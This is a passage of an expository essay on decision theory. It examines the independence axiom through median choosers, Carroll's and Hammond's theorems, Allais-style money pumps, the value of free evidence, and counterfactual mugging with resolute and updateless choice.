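The first inequality holds because the mean can't be further from the median than the outcomes are on average, and no point has a smaller average distance to the outcomes than the median.

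When an agent takes many independent gambles, the mean total grows in proportion to the number of gambles, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. The gap between the mean and the median therefore becomes small compared with the total.

Suppose a deal costs 30p and pays £1 with probability 40%. It gains 10p on average but usually loses money, so a median chooser refuses it when offered only one. If offered up to a hundred independent deals, the median chooser takes 99. The median number of wins is then 40, and the median gain is £40 − £29.70 = £10.30. A hundredth deal would cost another 30p and leave the median number of wins at 40. An agent maximising expected money would take all hundred, so the median chooser gives up only 10p of expected gain.

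*Expected utility without the independence axiom* proves a more general result, which doesn't assume the median. An agent will have to decide n times whether to accept a lottery. The lotteries are independent, their average utilities are all above some fixed positive number β, and their standard deviations are all below some fixed number K. The agent must have a utility function from the start, since otherwise these averages and standard deviations have no meaning. It need not maximise expected utility, but its preferences have to meet two conditions:

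- It isn't risk-loving, so it never prefers a lottery with a positive average to getting that average for certain.
- It values a sufficiently narrow lottery at nearly its average. For any small fraction ε, there is a δ such that if a lottery's standard deviation is less than δ times its average, the agent prefers it to getting a fraction 1 − ε of the average for certain.

Armstrong proves that if n is large enough, the agent must accept lotteries whose averages add up to at least 1 − ε of the total on offer. If it accepts everything, the total has an average μ of at least nβ and a standard deviation below K√n. For large n this standard deviation is less than δμ, so the agent prefers accepting everything to a guaranteed (1 − ε)μ. If it refused lotteries worth more than a fraction ε of the total, the remaining lotteries would have a combined average below (1 − ε)μ. Since the agent isn't risk-loving,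 it would like them no better than a guaranteed (1 − ε)μ, and therefore less than accepting everything.

If β is 1 and K is 10, for example, the total from ten thousand lotteries has a mean of at least 10,000 and a standard deviation below 1,000, which is less than a tenth of the mean. With a million lotteries, the standard deviation is less than a hundredth of the mean.

The median rule doesn't meet the first condition, because it values a 60% chance of $10 at $10, although the average is $6. But it still leads to the same conclusion. The median of accepting everything is at least μ − K√n, while the median of any selection that gives up more than a fraction ε of μ is at most (1 − ε)μ + K√n. For large n the first bound is greater, because μ grows faster than √n.

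The theorem has important limits. AlexMennen objected that an agent's decisions interact in complicated ways, so their effects on utility don't just add up. *On The Independence Axiom* makes a similar point about wealth that compounds. Suppose a bet multiplies your wealth by 1.5 if a coin lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. Each toss raises your average wealth by 5%, so after a hundred tosses the average is about 130 times what you started with. But the median outcome, fifty heads and fifty tails, leaves you with about 0.5% of your starting wealth, and the gap between the average and the median widens with more tosses.

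The median chooser still approaches expected utility maximisation, but with a different utility function. The logarithm of wealth does add up from toss to toss, and a policy with the highest median wealth also has the highest median logarithm of wealth. Armstrong's argument therefore applies to the logarithm, and over many tosses the median chooser acts more and more like an expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility. When gains add, as in the 30p deals, the chooser acts like one whose utility is proportional to money.

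Accumulation also has no effect on rare and extreme choices. Armstrong accepted this later in 2009, in *In conclusion*, and argued that expected utility is only one option for someone who expects to meet Pascal's mugger once. For such cases he recommended penalising lotteries with extremely large standard deviations. Such a penalty can lead to a dominated choice. A free ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion dollars is worth a million dollars on average, but has a standard deviation of about a billion. An agent that subtracts even a hundredth of the standard deviation from the average would refuse the ticket, although it could lose nothing by accepting.

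### The utilities behind an undominated policy

Expected utility can also arise without many decisions adding up. In *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences*, Carroll (2010) proved a result about a planner who must choose for other people and knows only roughly what their utility functions are, but it also applies directly to agents who choose a whole policy. One plan dominates another if it is sure to be better whichever plausible utility functions are the true ones.

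For a single agent that prefers larger prizes, the plausible utility functions are all those that increase with the prize, and dominance in this sense is stochastic dominance. Suppose there are finitely many policies and prizes, the prior is fixed, and the agent can also randomise among its policies. Carroll's theorem then implies that if no policy, randomised or not, dominates the agent's policy, that policy maximises expected utility for some increasing utility function. The converse is also true.

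We can see why this is true for the contestant by leaving out the fees and plotting each of her policies as a point, with its chance of at least $3,000 on the horizontal axis and its chance of $4,000 on the vertical axis. Randomising between two policies gives her the points on the line between them, so her policies together fill a solid shape with no dents. An undominated policy has nothing above it or to its right, so it lies on the upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line determines how much the step from $3,000 to $4,000 is worth compared with the step from nothing to $3,000. No policy lies beyond the line, so none has a higher expected utility. Most of Carroll's proof shows that we can always choose the line so that both steps have a positive value.

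Without randomising, the shape could have dents, and an undominated policy might lie in one, where no straight line can reach it. When the contestant thought her two scenarios equally likely, her original policy lay in such a dent. None of her other three policies dominated it, but a randomised policy did.

The number of policies also matters, because the theorem fails when there are infinitely many. Carroll shows this with the utility function ax − bx², where a and b are unknown positive numbers. Suppose a doctor can give any dose x of a drug between 0 and 1, and knows that the benefit is ax and the harm is bx². Giving no drug is undominated, because any other dose would be worse than none if b were large enough. But whatever a and b are, a small enough dose is better than none, so no plausible utility function makes zero the best dose.

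The theorem also covers several people at once. If no other plan is sure to be better for Alice or Bob and no worse for the other, their plan maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. In the numerical version, if Atlanta replaces Boston, Alice gains 1 and Bob loses 2. Their plan to fall back on Atlanta therefore fits a weighted sum only if Alice counts at least twice as much as Bob. Their choice of Boston when California isn't possible fits only if she counts at most twice as much. Unless she counts exactly twice as much, the couple seem to have changed their minds about whose happiness matters more, though only Bob's chance of a job changed.

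### One utility function for each problem

The contestant's utility function changes in the same way. When the scenario with the certain prize had a 20% chance, following her rule meant going for $4,000 in both scenarios. An expected utility maximiser would do the same if she valued $3,000 less than 80% as much as $4,000, for example if she valued money in proportion to its amount.

Now suppose she thinks the scenario with the certain prize has a 90% chance. Going for $3,000 in both scenarios scores $2,573, her original policy scores $2,556, and going for $4,000 in both scores $2,347. She will go for $3,000 in both, as would someone who values $3,000 more than 80% as much as $4,000. The policies she chooses under the two probabilities each maximise expected utility for some utility function, but no single function fits both, even though her rule for ranking lotteries has not changed.

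Her decision depends on which scenarios are possible as well as how probable they are. If she could face only the choice with the certain prize, she would take the prize. Adding a likely second scenario leads her to refuse it, although the original choice, including the fee, is unchanged.

These results imply that an agent choosing a whole policy will meet the cross-world standard in any single problem with finitely many options, provided it always prefers better chances, can randomise and carries out its policy. Border's theorem showed that an agent whose choices fit no utility function is wasting something on some prior. Carroll's implies that an agent that wastes nothing on its own prior acts as though it had a utility function. AlexMennen's complaint about paying for free chances therefore doesn't apply to this agent, and nobody could tell from watching it handle a single problem that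 it rejects the independence axiom.

Armstrong suggested something similar in the thread, writing that some utility function almost certainly leads to the same policy as the median rule, and that the agent's choices therefore satisfy independence once it has chosen its policy. Ties under the median rule are an exception, because the agent can then end up with a dominated policy that no increasing utility function would favour.

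AlexMennen's side can still object to how the agent chose its policy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are about a single choice between lotteries, and choosing a policy is such a choice. As V_V and AlexMennen both pointed out, the axioms still apply when an agent combines many decisions into one. The contestant ranks the lotteries her policies produce by a rule that violates independence, as we can see by comparing the policies she would choose under different priors.

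AlexMennen thought that an agent's preferences between outcomes shouldn't depend on which outcomes are available. Armstrong replied that human beings have to construct a utility function out of conflicting desires, and that the result will depend on the situations they have met or imagined. This is plausible as a description of people, but it is less clear why someone who had finished constructing a utility function should build another whenever the odds changed.

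An opponent could turn that change into a loss only by making both problems part of one gamble. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the contestant goes on a show where the certain prize is unlikely or one where it is likely. If she waits for the toss and then picks the best policy for that show, her two policies together fit no single utility function, and they may waste something, as her original choices in the two scenarios did. But if she knows about the toss beforehand, she can choose one policy for both shows, and that policy will again fit a single utility function. An agent that chose one policy for its whole life, covering every situation to which it gave any probability, would violate independence only in what it would have chosen if it had started with a different prior.

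## When new information overturns the plan

When an agent violates independence, learning part of what will happen can reverse its preference halfway through a plan. The contestant can decide before the show to turn down the certain $3,000, but she has to carry out that plan after the host has offered her the money, and by then she would rather take it.

### A switch with two settings

In *The Allais Paradox* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, built a game around this kind of reversal. He started from two choices. The first is between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The second is between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. Yudkowsky reports that most people prefer the certain $24,000 in the first and the 33% chance of $27,000 in the second. This is the common-ratio effect again, since the second pair is the first with each chance of winning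 multiplied by 0.34. However, a commenter who looked up the experiments found that in 43% of them, the most common answer was to go for the larger prize both times.

In the game, an operator rolls a hundred-sided die at noon. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and the player gets nothing. Otherwise, the operator checks a switch at 12:05. If the switch is at A, he pays the player $24,000. If it is at B, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays her $27,000 unless it shows 34.

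The switch starts at A. Before noon, the player is choosing between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000, so she pays the operator a penny to move the switch to B. Suppose the die then shows 12. She is now choosing between a certain $24,000 and a 33/34 chance of $27,000, so she pays another penny to move the switch back to A. She has paid two cents, and the switch is back where it started. If the die had shown more than 34, she would have paid one cent for a setting that had no effect. The diner lost money to the waiter in the same way, but each of the player's choices looks more sensible on its own than his did.

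Her ranking of lotteries can stay the same throughout. Suppose she uses the same kind of rule as the contestant, but cares more about certainty and treats a chance p of a prize as worth p/(5 − 4p) of it. She then values the two settings as follows:

| When she judges | Switch at A | Switch at B |
|---|---|---|
| Before noon | $2,242 | $2,421 |
| After noon, if the game goes on | $24,000 | $23,447 |

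Before noon, B is worth $179 more to her than A, but after noon A is worth $553 more than B. So the operator could charge her $150 to switch from A to B and then $500 to switch back.

In a follow-up, *Zut Allais* (2008), Yudkowsky attributed the flip to how far apart two probabilities seem. To people with these preferences, the step from 33/34 to certainty seems far bigger than the step from 33% to 34%. News about the die changes which of these steps the player faces, and her preference changes as a result.

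One reader of the first essay said he would happily pay both cents, just as he doesn't regret paying for health insurance in a year when he stays well. But insurance gives him cover he wouldn't otherwise have, while the player's two payments leave her with the same chances of winning she would have had if she had paid nothing. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) gives a better version of his defence. If someone values certain prospects for their own sake, and not just for the outcomes they may lead to, paying both cents doesn't show that she is irrational, because each cent bought the prospect she wanted at the time.

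### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived the independence axiom from principles about how an agent should behave in decision trees, which diagram choices and chance events in the order they occur. Writers on the subject usually reduce his argument to two premises.

One premise is dynamic consistency, which requires an agent, at each later point, to carry out the plan it preferred at the start. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) gives a precise version from the philosopher Edward McClennen. It requires that, at every point in the decision tree, the best plans be exactly what remains of the plans that were best at the start. The other premise is separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what is still possible.

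The player can't satisfy both dynamic consistency and separability. Before noon, she wants the switch to be at B at 12:05, so dynamic consistency requires her to still want it at B after the die has shown 12. But the 66 losing numbers can no longer come up. By separability, she should now choose as if someone had offered her either $24,000 or a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and between those she prefers A, the $24,000.

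She can meet both requirements only if she prefers the same setting before and after the roll. The argument doesn't depend on the figure of 34% or on the losing prize being nothing. For any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above zero, an agent that satisfies both premises must prefer

A to B if and only if it prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C

which is the independence axiom.

Hammond used different labels. In Grilo's (2026) summary, which Hammond approved and which has the same title as his paper, "consistency" means that an agent treats the part of the tree still ahead as a decision problem in its own right, which is closer to separability. "Consequentialism" means that if two trees make the same consequences achievable, the agent must end up with the same consequences in both, whatever their shape. Dynamic consistency enters the argument through this second condition, which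 implies that the player's game must end as it would if she chose once and for all between complete plans.

Hammond's third premise is that the agent has a rule for every logically possible finite decision tree. An agent satisfies the three premises if and only if its behaviour fits preferences that are complete and transitive and that obey both independence and a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. If those preferences are also continuous, the agent maximises expected utility.

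Hammond needs the third premise to construct, for each violation of independence, a tree like Yudkowsky's in which the violation causes trouble. The theorem therefore counts against Houshalter's agent, which has no earlier plan to keep or abandon, only if we accept Gustafsson's premise about possible situations.

The argument also depends on treating a 34% chance of reaching a certain $24,000 as equivalent to a 34% chance of $24,000. A player who rejects this could first decide that she wants setting A if the game continues, and then value the game as a 34% chance of getting A. She would want A both before and after noon, so she would never pay to move the switch. But she would still choose the 33% chance of $27,000 if someone offered her the same odds in a single draw. Her preference would then depend on how many dice the operator rolls, which is hard to justify if she cares only about the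 money.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, supports his conclusion with an example from Savage, who had given the common answers to Allais's questions and then changed his mind. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small beside the price of the car. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio, and realises that he was about to make a mistake. Hammond calls such mistakes predictably regrettable, because the buyer could have noticed them before paying, and puts Allais's preferences in the same class.

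The example shows that people can judge the same choice differently when they see it as part of something larger. It is less useful for deciding which judgement to trust. We side with the buyer's second thought because the price of the car has no bearing on how much he would enjoy a radio. But someone who rejects separability thinks the player's 66 losing numbers do bear on her choice, because they determine whether she has a sure gain to protect when she makes her plan.

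### Keeping the plan and dropping separability

*On The Independence Axiom* accepts Hammond's theorem but denies that it makes independence rationally required. Because the two premises together imply independence, an agent that violates it must give up at least one of them, but can choose which. The essay recommends keeping dynamic consistency and giving up separability. The operator collects a second penny only because the player changes her mind after noon. If she leaves the switch at B, she has paid one cent for a 33% chance of $27,000, which is what she wanted when she paid.

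This reasoning is correct about money pumps. An agent that always carries out the plan it ranked first will never pay for a change and then pay to undo it, because it would have ranked doing nothing higher.

Economists who study ambiguity (unknown odds) face the same choice between premises and disagree about which to give up. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) gives up dynamic consistency, partly because experimenters often find that people violate it. Hanany and Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency and give up separability. Others, including Li and Gul and Pesendorfer, keep both premises and give up the assumption about how chances combine.

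Hill (2013) argues that the conflict comes partly from testing agents on events a theorist picked, when dynamic consistency should concern the contingencies the agent itself expects and plans for. Hill is discussing ambiguity, but the idea also applies to the switch. A player who knows she will see the die before 12:05 should already plan for a result of 34 or less. She wants A in that case, so she has no reason to plan on B.

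The main example in *On The Independence Axiom* is an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of their wealth. This amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, much as the median chooser did with compounding bets, so no news can upset the plan. The essay instead says the investor never wants to abandon the strategy partway through because they judge a whole sequence of bets at once. The investor violates independence only by switching to another utility function when gains add rather than compound. The player's case is harder, because the news arrives in the middle of a single game and she does prefer A if she considers only what is left.

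### Four players at the same switch

Decision theorists distinguish several ways to handle such a conflict. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduce them with Homer's story of Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens sing and then sail home. A naive Ulysses sets out unbound, intending to sail past, and stays on the island forever once he hears the song. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees this and has the crew tie him to the mast.

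Like Ulysses, the player will not want later what she plans now, although her ranking of lotteries never changes, whereas the sirens change what Ulysses wants. To compare the different kinds of chooser, suppose the operator will move the switch to B only before noon and back to A only after noon, for a penny each time.

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best at the moment and starts on it, without asking whether she will finish it. She pays a penny to move the switch to B, meaning to leave it there. If the die shows 34 or less, she pays another to move it back. She violates the within-world standard, because she has paid for what she could have had for free in the world she is actually in. She violates the cross-world standard too, since no utility function fits both moves. (The operator has to refuse moves to B after noon. Otherwise a naive player would put off her payment, in case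 the game ended first, and would no longer want to make it when the time came.)

A sophisticated chooser works backwards. She sees that if she moved the switch to B, she would later move it back, so she leaves it at A and pays nothing. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave this answer, saying he would save one cent or two depending on the die. She passes the money-pump test in this game, and her behaviour here fits a utility function, though her preferences don't. However, she ends up with a 34% chance of $24,000. If she had paid a penny to move the switch to B and left it there, she would have had a 33% chance of $27,000, which she prefers by $179.

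A resolute chooser pays one penny to move the switch to B and leaves it there, even if the die shows 12. McClennen developed this approach in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) observes that an agent can always avoid dominated plans by sticking to the plan it judged best at the start. But the agent then can't simplify a large problem by solving it backwards, one choice at a time, because what it should do at the end depends on the whole decision tree.

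The resolute player can't be money-pumped. But like the diner who had planned to stick with cake, she passes the same-information test only if her earlier plan counts as information. Someone with the same preferences who joined the game at 12:02 would pay to move the switch to A.

An updateless chooser asks which policy was best by her prior, before she learned anything, and does what it requires in her present situation, even if she never made a plan. If she is there before noon, she does the same as the resolute player and pays one penny. If she first hears about the game at 12:02, after the die has shown 12, she still leaves the switch at B, because she would have chosen that policy before the roll.

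The agent in Wei Dai's original 2009 updateless decision theory maximised expected utility, so Yudkowsky's game would cause it no difficulty. The updateless player here ranks policies by a rule that violates independence. *On The Independence Axiom* draws on a comment by Garrabrant that connects updatelessness to rejecting independence. In his view, every argument for expected utility assumes that once you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which you would have observed something else. An updateless agent still cares about those worlds, so it has no reason to accept separability.

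Both the resolute and the updateless player satisfy the within-world standard if earlier plans count as information. Within this game they also act as if they had a single utility function, such as one proportional to money. Only the updateless player acts as if she had a single utility function across every situation her prior covers, provided that no available policy, randomised or not, dominates hers. A resolute player who makes a new plan for each game will take the certain $24,000 in one game and refuse it in another, so she can still violate the cross-world standard.

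### When the switch starts at B

The sophisticated player does less well if the operator changes the game slightly. Suppose the switch starts at B. Before noon, the operator offers to lock it there for $1. If the player refuses and the die shows 34 or less, he offers to move the switch to A for free.

She knows that she would accept the free move, since by then she would prefer A. Refusing the lock would therefore give her a 34% chance of $24,000, while buying it costs a dollar and gives her a 33% chance of $27,000. She prefers to buy it, and would have paid up to $179. But she could have had the same 33% chance of $27,000 for free by refusing both offers. Refusing both dominates the plan she follows, which leaves her a dollar worse off in every outcome.

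*Money-Pump Arguments* uses the same money pump against violations of independence, with Gustafsson's abstract lotteries instead of the switch. As with the dean's offer to confirm the full professorship for $20, the player pays to end the game early because she doesn't trust herself with the choice that would follow.

*On The Independence Axiom* at first described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps, because they never adopt a plan they will later abandon. Elliott Thornley objected that under the usual definition, which Gustafsson also uses, an agent is money-pumped if it knowingly pays for what it could have kept for free, even if nobody leads it through a series of trades. The essay now includes a note conceding that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not.

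The results of the two games are as follows:

| Chooser | Switch starts at A | Switch starts at B |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 34% chance of $24,000, less one or two cents | 34% chance of $24,000 |
| Sophisticated | 34% chance of $24,000 | 33% chance of $27,000, less $1 |
| Resolute | 33% chance of $27,000, less one cent | 33% chance of $27,000 |
| Updateless | 33% chance of $27,000, less one cent | 33% chance of $27,000 |

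Foresight protects a player from one pump but exposes her to the one in the second game. The naive player loses nothing to the operator in that game. She refuses the lock because she expects to keep the switch at B without it, and then accepts the free move to A.

Because of the lock, an agent that violates independence and follows its preferences at every moment needs luck in the offers it meets to satisfy the within-world standard, even if it thinks ahead. An agent that violates independence can guarantee that it meets the standard only if it is willing to stick to a policy when, considering only what is still possible, it would prefer to do something else. Whether sticking to the policy is rational is a separate question.

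### What free evidence is worth

The sophisticated player pays for the lock because of what she will learn at noon. If the operator didn't tell her the result of the die until after 12:05, she would be happy to leave the switch at B. So she would rather not learn the result at noon, even for free.

This would never happen to an agent that maximises expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such an agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it chooses.

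The walker with the umbrella can illustrate his theorem, with the same utilities as before: 1 for a dry walk without the umbrella, 0.8 for a walk with it and 0 for a soaking. Suppose that a forecast is equally likely to give a 10% or a 60% chance of rain. Before she reads it, she thinks the chance of rain is 35%. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.65, so she would do better to take it and get 0.8. If she reads the forecast first, she leaves the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 10%, for an expected utility of 0.9, and takes it when the chance is 60%, for 0.8. Her average is

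½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.85

so the forecast is worth 0.05 to her. If its two possible messages were 30% and 40% instead, she would take the umbrella either way. The forecast would then be useless, but it would do her no harm.

The proof is short. Let e be a possible piece of evidence, P(e) its probability, and EU(a | e) the expected utility of act a once the agent has seen e. Then

Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

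An agent that looks at the evidence before acting can pick the best act for each piece of evidence, instead of one act for all of them. Looking can't lower its expected utility, because it could still pick the act it would have chosen without looking, whatever the evidence. Its expected utility is higher if some possible evidence would make another act strictly better than that one.

Good's theorem assumes that gathering evidence does not itself make the agent worse off or change the outcomes of the acts. It also assumes that the agent expects to revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. The proof also requires the value of a plan to be the average of its values after each possible piece of evidence. This is true of expected utility but not of rules that violate independence.

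### Paying not to look

Suppose the operator rolls the hundred-sided die under a cup at noon. The player has to set the switch by 12:05 and may lift the cup first. If she doesn't look, she sets the switch to B and has a 33% chance of $27,000, which she values at $2,421. If she looks, she sets it to A whenever the game is still on, which gives her a 34% chance of $24,000. She values that at $2,242, so she would pay up to $179 to avoid looking. An expected utility maximiser would choose the same setting whether or not she looked, so she wouldn't pay to look or to avoid looking.

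We can construct a case like this for any agent that prefers A to B but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. We let the agent find out, before it chooses, whether it will get C. If it learns that it won't and then decides again, it will pick A, so its overall prospects will be the mixture it likes less. In 1988 the economist Peter Wakker raised this aversion to information as a general objection to theories that give up independence. The ambiguity-averse agent who paid a dollar not to learn whether two balls matched had the same problem, but with unknown odds.

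The player values some kinds of information. Suppose the operator has already rolled both dice, and she may look at both or neither. If she looks, she can choose B when it wins and A when only A wins. This gives her a 33% chance of $27,000 and a 1% chance of $24,000, which she values at $2,511, so she would pay up to $90 to see the dice. Complete information can't hurt her, because she then chooses between certain amounts and takes the larger one. The harm comes from partial information, which leaves her with a new gamble to assess.

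The philosopher Lara Buchak, whose theory allows preferences like the player's, thinks it can be reasonable to refuse free evidence if it might be misleading. Suppose the player can bet $100 at even odds on a horse she thinks has a 26% chance of winning. She won't bet. A tipster offers to tell her, for free, what he has heard from the stable. The news has a 20% chance of being good. If it is good, the horse has a 90% chance of winning; otherwise, the horse has a 10% chance.

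If the news is good, the player will bet, because she values that bet at about $29. But before she hears the news, listening means an 18% chance of winning $100 and a 2% chance of losing $100. Her rule values that gamble at about −$5, so she would pay a few dollars not to listen. If she maximised expected money, listening would be worth $16 to her.

She is easier to sympathise with here than in the case of the cup. She is cautious, and the tip could lead her to lose $100 she would otherwise have kept. But if the news is good, she will be glad to make the bet that worries her, so she is protecting herself from a decision she would regard as correct at the time.

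Steele and Stefánsson mention a related drawback of giving up expected utility: an agent may be averse to having more choices later. The player who pays for the lock does so to remove an option, just as Ulysses does when he has himself tied to the mast. Her own preferences create the problem, however, rather than an outside influence like the sirens.

A resolute player has no reason to avoid information or choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* explains that receiving information before a decision instead of after it only adds to an agent's possible strategies, because the agent is free to ignore what it learns. The resolute player can lift the cup, see a 12 and still leave the switch at B, or listen to the tipster and still keep her $100. The updateless player can do the same. A sophisticated player can't count on ignoring the news, because she expects to do whatever she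 prefers once she has heard it.

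## Whether to keep to a policy after learning which world is real

After the die has shown 12, the resolute player would rather have the certain $24,000, but she leaves the switch at B because of a plan she made before noon. We can't judge from her case alone whether this is sensible, because a critic can blame the conflict on her preferences, which violate the independence axiom. If she obeyed the axiom, her plan and her present preference would agree. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, even agents that obey the axiom face the same conflict.

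### A hundred dollars on tails

Vladimir Nesov published the puzzle in 2009. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You hear about this only after the coin has landed tails and Omega is asking for your money.

Suppose that your utility is proportional to money. Your two policies then compare as follows:

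| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss | Value once you know it is tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $4,950 is the average of the two outcomes, ½ × $10,000 + ½ × (−$100). Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays, but after it, paying can only lose you money.

Expected utility maximisers normally avoid this kind of conflict because the best plan consists of the best choice in each branch. But that is true only if choices in one branch don't affect payoffs in another, and here what you would do on tails determines what you get on heads.

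Neither policy dominates the other, since paying carries a 50% chance of losing $100. But the conflict can lead an expected utility maximiser to a dominated policy. Suppose that before Omega makes its prediction, someone offers you a $1 device that will automatically pay Omega the $100 if it asks. If you know that you would otherwise refuse, the device is worth $4,950 to you, so you buy it. You then gain $9,999 on heads and lose $101 on tails. If you had declined the device and paid when asked, you would have gained $10,000 on heads and lost only $100 on tails. You have made the same mistake as the sophisticated player who bought the lock, although you obey the independence axiom.

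According to LessWrong's reference page on the puzzle, people generally agree that you should commit in advance to paying if you can. They disagree about what to do if you didn't. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act can bring about, you should refuse, because paying can't change how the coin landed. You should also refuse under evidential decision theory, which treats your own act as evidence about the world, because you already know the result. Under updateless decision theory, you should pay.

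If Omega plays the game regularly, even a causal decision theorist has a reason to pay, because paying now may make Omega expect payment next time. The hard case is a single game that you didn't know about beforehand.

### Planning to pay and then refusing

The researcher Abram Demski argued for paying Omega in a LessWrong discussion with a poster who doubted that you should. He said that people who think about how to make decisions are partly deciding how they want to choose in future, and from that standpoint they would want to pay. He counts it against a decision method if it would make them wish in advance that they could override it later.

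He illustrated this with a trip to the shop. There is nothing wrong with setting out for the shop and going home when you learn that it's closed, because you changed your mind in response to news. But if you had planned to go even if the shop was closed, it would be strange to go home on learning that it was, because your plan had already allowed for that news.

Someone who thinks beforehand that they should pay on tails, and then refuses because the coin landed tails, is like the second shopper. So is the naive player, who plans to leave the switch at B if the die shows 34 or less and then moves it when the die shows 12. The walker who takes an umbrella after reading the forecast is like the first shopper, because she had no plan to leave it at home regardless of the forecast.

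The shop example shows that something is wrong with planning to pay and then refusing, but it doesn't show which half is the mistake, since someone who intended all along to refuse would be just as consistent. Demski's further reason for preferring the plan is that we should judge a method by what adopting it is worth to us now, when we are choosing between methods. He thinks it would be circular to judge methods by how well they do once the coin has landed tails, because the refuser already uses that standard, and any method passes if we judge it by its own standard.

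The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne took a different view in 2004. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece has a utility equal to its size, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, which lowers her utility by 10. No single piece determines whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so Eve always gains by accepting the next one. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she might take the first ten and refuse the rest, which would give her almost the whole apple.

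Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve isn't irrational and just lacks a way to bind herself. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) generalises this into the Binding Principle, that a decision theory's bad results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. He argues that we should reject it, comparing it to a principle that philosophers had used to excuse theories with bad results only for agents who can't randomise.

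The Binding Principle would excuse someone who refuses to pay Omega, because that person would do well if they could bind themselves. But it would equally excuse people who violate independence, since the sophisticated player buys the lock only because she can't hold herself to a plan for free. So an expected utility maximiser who uses the principle to defend refusing Omega can't also use money pumps to show that violating independence is irrational.

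### The world that did not happen

The poster argued against paying because the coin has landed tails, so the world in which you receive $10,000 isn't real. You might have promised to pay if someone had asked you beforehand, but nobody did. Repeating that you would have missed out on $10,000 on heads doesn't answer this argument, because the refuser already accepts this and denies that it matters.

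Nesov contrasted the case with Newcomb's problem, in which Omega offers you a closed box and an open one containing $1,000. Omega has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Acting as though you had committed yourself to taking only the closed box gets you $1 million, but paying Omega on tails for the same reason just leaves you $100 poorer. Many defenders of taking one box argue that rational agents should win, and he observed that this slogan could also be a reason to keep the $100.

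The poster also gave a version with higher stakes, in which Omega asks to cut off your hand and would have saved your life on heads if it predicted you would agree. You might well wish in advance to be someone who agrees, but you would be strongly tempted to keep your hand. Demski answered with a case of mutual trust, in which someone is willing to risk great harm to save your life because they trust you to do the same for them. This is a good reason to make sacrifices for other people, but those people are real, and the poster's objection was that the version of you who sees heads is not.

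One suggestion in the discussion was that this other version may be real. If Omega predicts people by simulating them in detail, you might be the simulation. Suppose Omega runs the simulation only on heads, to find out what you would do on tails. Someone who seems to see tails is then as likely to be in the simulation as outside it. Paying has a one-half chance of winning the real you $10,000 and a one-half chance of costing $100, so its expected value is again $4,950. This could persuade even someone who cares only about what is real. But the argument depends on how Omega makes its predictions, so it doesn't show that we should care about worlds that don't exist.

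LessWrong's page describes a symmetrical version called the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way, while one that always refuses gets nothing.

Always refusing is a dominated policy here, and it even does worse in every world, which wasn't true of the contestant's policy. Yet a refuser who sees heads can still reason that Omega has already decided whether to pay the $10,000, based on what they would have done on tails, so paying would only lose them $100. The example shows that this reasoning can cost an agent money in the world it is actually in. It doesn't quite show that you should pay in the original game, where paying on tails gains you nothing.

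The same conflict can arise in an ordinary card game, without a being like Omega. In a game from *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob is very good at predicting how she plays. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows her low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar on each high card, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents each time. To keep her high cards secret, she has to hide her low ones too, even though hiding a low card costs her 25 cents.

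Alice's situation has the same structure as the mugging but seems less contrived, because keeping a secret often requires people to stay silent even when they have nothing to hide. Most people would see the point of her policy. But if she plays only once, she can still ask why she should lose 25 cents to protect a high card she doesn't have.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives a general reason to doubt that plans and actions must agree. He argues that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future choices like another person's. Two prisoners who betray each other both do worse than if they had both stayed silent, but each did the best they could with the one choice they controlled. Similarly, an agent's choices can each be rational even if together they make a bad plan.

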